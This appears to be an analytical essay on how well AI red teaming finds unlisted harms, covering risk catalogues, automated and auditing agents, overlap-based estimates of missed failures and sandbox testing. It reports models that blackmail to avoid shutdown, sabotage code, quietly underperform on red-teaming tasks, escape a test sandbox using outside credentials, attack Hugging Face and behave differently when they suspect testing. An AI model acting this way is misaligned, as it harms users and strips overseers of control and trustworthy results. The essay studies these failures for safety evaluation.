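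Experts usually get more time than crowdworkers. In two of the six exercises, testing continued for six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Feffer and colleagues found no exercise that gave a large crowd both open instructions and plenty of time. They suggest trying this and having experts assess the results.

The definition of failure is harder to get right. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, raises the question of who gets to decide what counts as bad behaviour. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) advise defining failure before testing starts, and they include refusals of legitimate requests. A fixed definition makes results easier to compare, but a tester who finds a harm outside it may have nowhere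 to report it. The chatbot company could keep its definition for scoring and still ask testers to write down anything else that worried them.

### When the categories come from a catalogue

Many red teams take their categories from a risk catalogue, so they can miss the risks it leaves out. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with NIST in 2024. For the qualifying round, 457 people enrolled to test three AI systems. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organizers then chose two teams from the 30 highest scorers to test office software at a security conference. The teams looked for six kinds of failure taken from NIST's generative AI profile.

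The teams found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards in two days, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. But finding new ways to cause listed harms doesn't show that red teaming finds harms missing from the list. NIST's profile has no category for loss of control, for example, so none of the six categories would have led the teams to look for it.

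The organizers asked the teams to judge the catalogue as well as the software, which is an easy way to learn what a catalogue lacks. Nobody published the teams' report, as a participant confirms in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), so outsiders have had to rely on press accounts.

Automated searches can depend on a catalogue even more heavily. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a program that took 314 categories from a published catalogue and wrote its own tests for each. These tests covered about as wide a range as tests written by people and got harmful answers much more often, with the rate for one small model rising from 21% to 90%. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that another program reached full coverage, meaning at least one failure in each of its nine risk categories, within its first 500 successful attacks. Full coverage doesn't show that the list is complete, because the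 program would also have reached it if one of the nine categories had been left off.

Measures of novelty have a similar limitation. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores each finding by its distance from known attacks and public tests, so a new attack that produces a familiar harm can score well.

Open-ended searches avoid this problem, but only two of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed started without a fixed idea of which harms to look for. Testers given vague instructions may also spend their time on failures that would hardly matter in real use. The chatbot company could give half its testers a catalogue and the other half only a description of the patients, then compare the kinds of harm each half found.

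A harm that testers discover in an open search can later become a category in a directed search. Kennedy and colleagues say an exercise in Singapore, which looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages, produced useful data for building benchmarks.

### People, programs and auditing agents

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) points out that manual red teaming is slow and expensive, and that people overlook some kinds of attack. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), programs succeeded more often than people on most challenges, especially those that called for systematic exploration, but people sometimes did better when a challenge required creative reasoning. Thinking of an unlisted harm probably requires more creativity than working through variations of a listed one. Zhang and Suh (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support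 the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, argue that automation should support human testers instead of replacing them, though they acknowledge that it can spare people from distressing material.

An auditing agent is an AI model that tests another model in an invented situation. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a widely used tool of this kind. A researcher writes a "seed", a short description of a situation. In one seed, an AI system at a hospital learns that managers will shut down any system that recommends expensive treatments. The auditor then plays the people in the story, invents their files and adapts to what the other model does. A judge model scores the record of the interaction on 36 scales, including a catch-all scale for misaligned behaviour.

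This catch-all is more useful than "anything else" on a list of risks, because the judge has a specific event to assess. But the judge can only notice behaviour that the auditor provokes, and the auditor starts from the seed. Anthropic said in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, so people had to supply the ideas. The main gain was speed. Recreating one experiment took about 15 minutes, compared with more than an afternoon to build it by hand.

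Petri's first release had 111 seeds. Six months before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more, including some about AI agents colluding. Anthropic recommends looking for ideas in real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. If the memory view is right, these sources would mostly produce familiar dangers, but Anthropic also recommends including situations that seem implausible or would matter only for more capable models.

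Simulated scenarios have revealed some specific kinds of failure. Researchers had already found that models would sometimes blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more, in which models sabotaged code, helped with fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. The NIST exercise produced far more findings (139), but each of these four is a type of behaviour that someone could add to a list of AI risks.

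Auditing agents may be worst at finding the most severe failures. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), when existing auditors are asked to play a malicious user trying to cause a catastrophe, they either refuse or fail to get the model being tested to help, so estimates of catastrophic risk come out too low. This is unusually direct evidence that severity can make a failure harder to find, although the researchers were arguing for their own auditor.

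A developer also can't assume that an AI tester will perform as well as it can. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red teaming, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*).

### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues called red teaming useful, but said that offering it as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater". The six exercises they examined had such different goals, testers and methods that an outsider would learn very little from the statement "we red-teamed the model". The organisers of only three exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour they found, and none published the full cost. None of the exercises led a company to withhold a model. Feffer and colleagues wanted reports to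 identify the important risks that testers had knowingly left out.

Some of this has improved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, though evidence other than red teaming may have contributed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that some misalignment appears only in particular contexts and may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Anyone can inspect Petri's seeds and scoring scales, and Anthropic has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

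Exercises have also become much larger. By late 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* drew on 19 public competitions and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations, more than 200 times as many as in the 2022 exercise. Gray Swan publishes results for each model but keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. All the results still fall within nine risk areas that Gray Swan chose.

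Red-teaming results remain difficult to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when a success rate can count as a measurement of safety. Suppose each attempt to get fatal advice from a chatbot has an independent 1% chance of working. A tester who makes one attempt per question will report a success rate of about 1%. A tester who makes 100 attempts per question, and counts the question as a success if any attempt works, will report about 63% for the same chatbot.

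Much of the testing still takes place inside AI companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Figures for the cost of finding each new failure are scarce. Incidents can still change a company's assessment after its planned tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents during tests of hacking ability.

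### Estimating what two teams have missed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team finding nothing does not show that the risk is low. But two teams that search independently can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many failures both missed, as two teams listing hazards can.

Suppose one team finds 40 failures and the other finds 30, with 12 in common. The estimated total is:

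40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failures, so about 42 of the estimated 100 are still undiscovered. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) calls this method the Lincoln Index and describes its use in software security. One team reviews some code and leaves the flaws it finds unfixed, then another team searches the same code. AI red teams don't seem to publish such estimates.

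This estimate can be far too low when some failures are much harder to find than others. Suppose that there are really 250 failures, of which 50 are easy and 200 are hard. The first team finds 60% of the easy ones, the second finds 40%, and each finds 5% of the hard ones. On average, the results would be:

| | Total | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy failures | 50 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
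| Hard failures | 200 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| **All failures** | **250** | **40** | **30** | **12.5** |

The estimate is now 40 × 30 / 12.5 = 96, less than half the true total. Nearly all the overlap comes from easy failures, because the teams rarely find the same hard one. Of the roughly 190 failures that neither team finds, about 180 are hard.

The worst failures are likely to be among those that are hard to find. Some appear only in rare or critical situations, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that red teams often don't know how to look for such failures. An estimate of 96 failures could therefore be reasonable for embarrassing answers but far too low for fatal ones.

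The chatbot company would learn more by doing the calculation separately for severe failures. If one team found four potentially fatal failures and the other found three, with none in common, the formula would require dividing by zero. The company couldn't put a useful upper limit on how many severe failures remained, and a reassuring total of 100 would hide that.

The teams also have to be independent. If both used the same catalogue and 24 of their findings matched, the estimated total would drop to 50, and the 46 they had found would seem to be almost all of them. If they instead divided the work and had only three findings in common, the estimate would rise to 400, which could be much too high.

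Researchers can also measure what testers miss by planting failures for them to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. They knew which behaviour each model had, so they could check whether an auditing agent found it. The agent's success varied greatly with how they had trained the model. But someone had to think of each behaviour before planting it, so a high score is only weak evidence that the agent would find failures nobody has imagined.

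Tests that use known flaws are also likely to overstate how well a search method works. Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Someone had already found all of those, so the model would probably find a smaller share of the flaws that nobody has found. An unnamed security firm also reported that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other leading model the firm had tested, which suggests that several searchers can miss the same flaw.

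Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, rejects the idea that undiscovered software vulnerabilities have a manageable total to estimate. He finds no reason to think the supply is limited in practice, and recommends repairing vulnerabilities quickly and building resilient systems. The same objection applies to chatbots if every new wording that produces a bad answer counts as a separate failure. The objection is weaker if the teams count kinds of failure, such as "tells a patient to stop a blood thinner", but then they have to agree on where one kind ends and another begins.

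### What nobody can safely provoke

A red team can't let an AI agent attack a real hospital to see how much damage it would do. Even a test that isn't meant to reach the outside world can do so, as happened when agents being tested for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

Testers can stop before the dangerous step and ask experts how much harm would have followed. Oathout and colleagues recommend this for coding agents, with cyber experts judging whether what the agent built is dangerous. Testers can also simulate the situation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulation, built on Petri, of a coding agent working inside an AI company. Researchers can use it to look for sabotage without giving the agent anything real to sabotage.

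Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment). The model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, Help Net Security reports. However, Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

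In 43% of the records from Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge linked a choice the model made to its awareness of being tested. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, a reader can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

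Anthropic reports that an auditor's simulations became more realistic when researchers gave it real code, tools and instructions from deployed systems. Its realism score in tests of reward hacking rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models cheated about as often as before, which suggests that the artificial details had not distorted that test much. But trying to escape human control is a much more serious failure than cheating on a task, and a model might hide it more carefully.

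Making a test more realistic can also make its results harder to interpret. With the changes in Petri 2.0, signs that Claude models recognised a test fell by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The researchers read the records and found that some models had overlooked the opportunity to misbehave, because it now appeared later and among more routine material. A model that overlooks the opportunity gets the same good score as one that notices it and declines.

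Even a perfect simulation of the medicines chatbot would not show whether real patients follow its advice. A red team can check whether the chatbot tells someone to stop taking a blood thinner, and another AI model can play the patient, but nobody can ethically give that advice to real patients and count how many follow it. To estimate how many patients would die, the company would need other evidence, such as pharmacists' experience and records of past medication errors.
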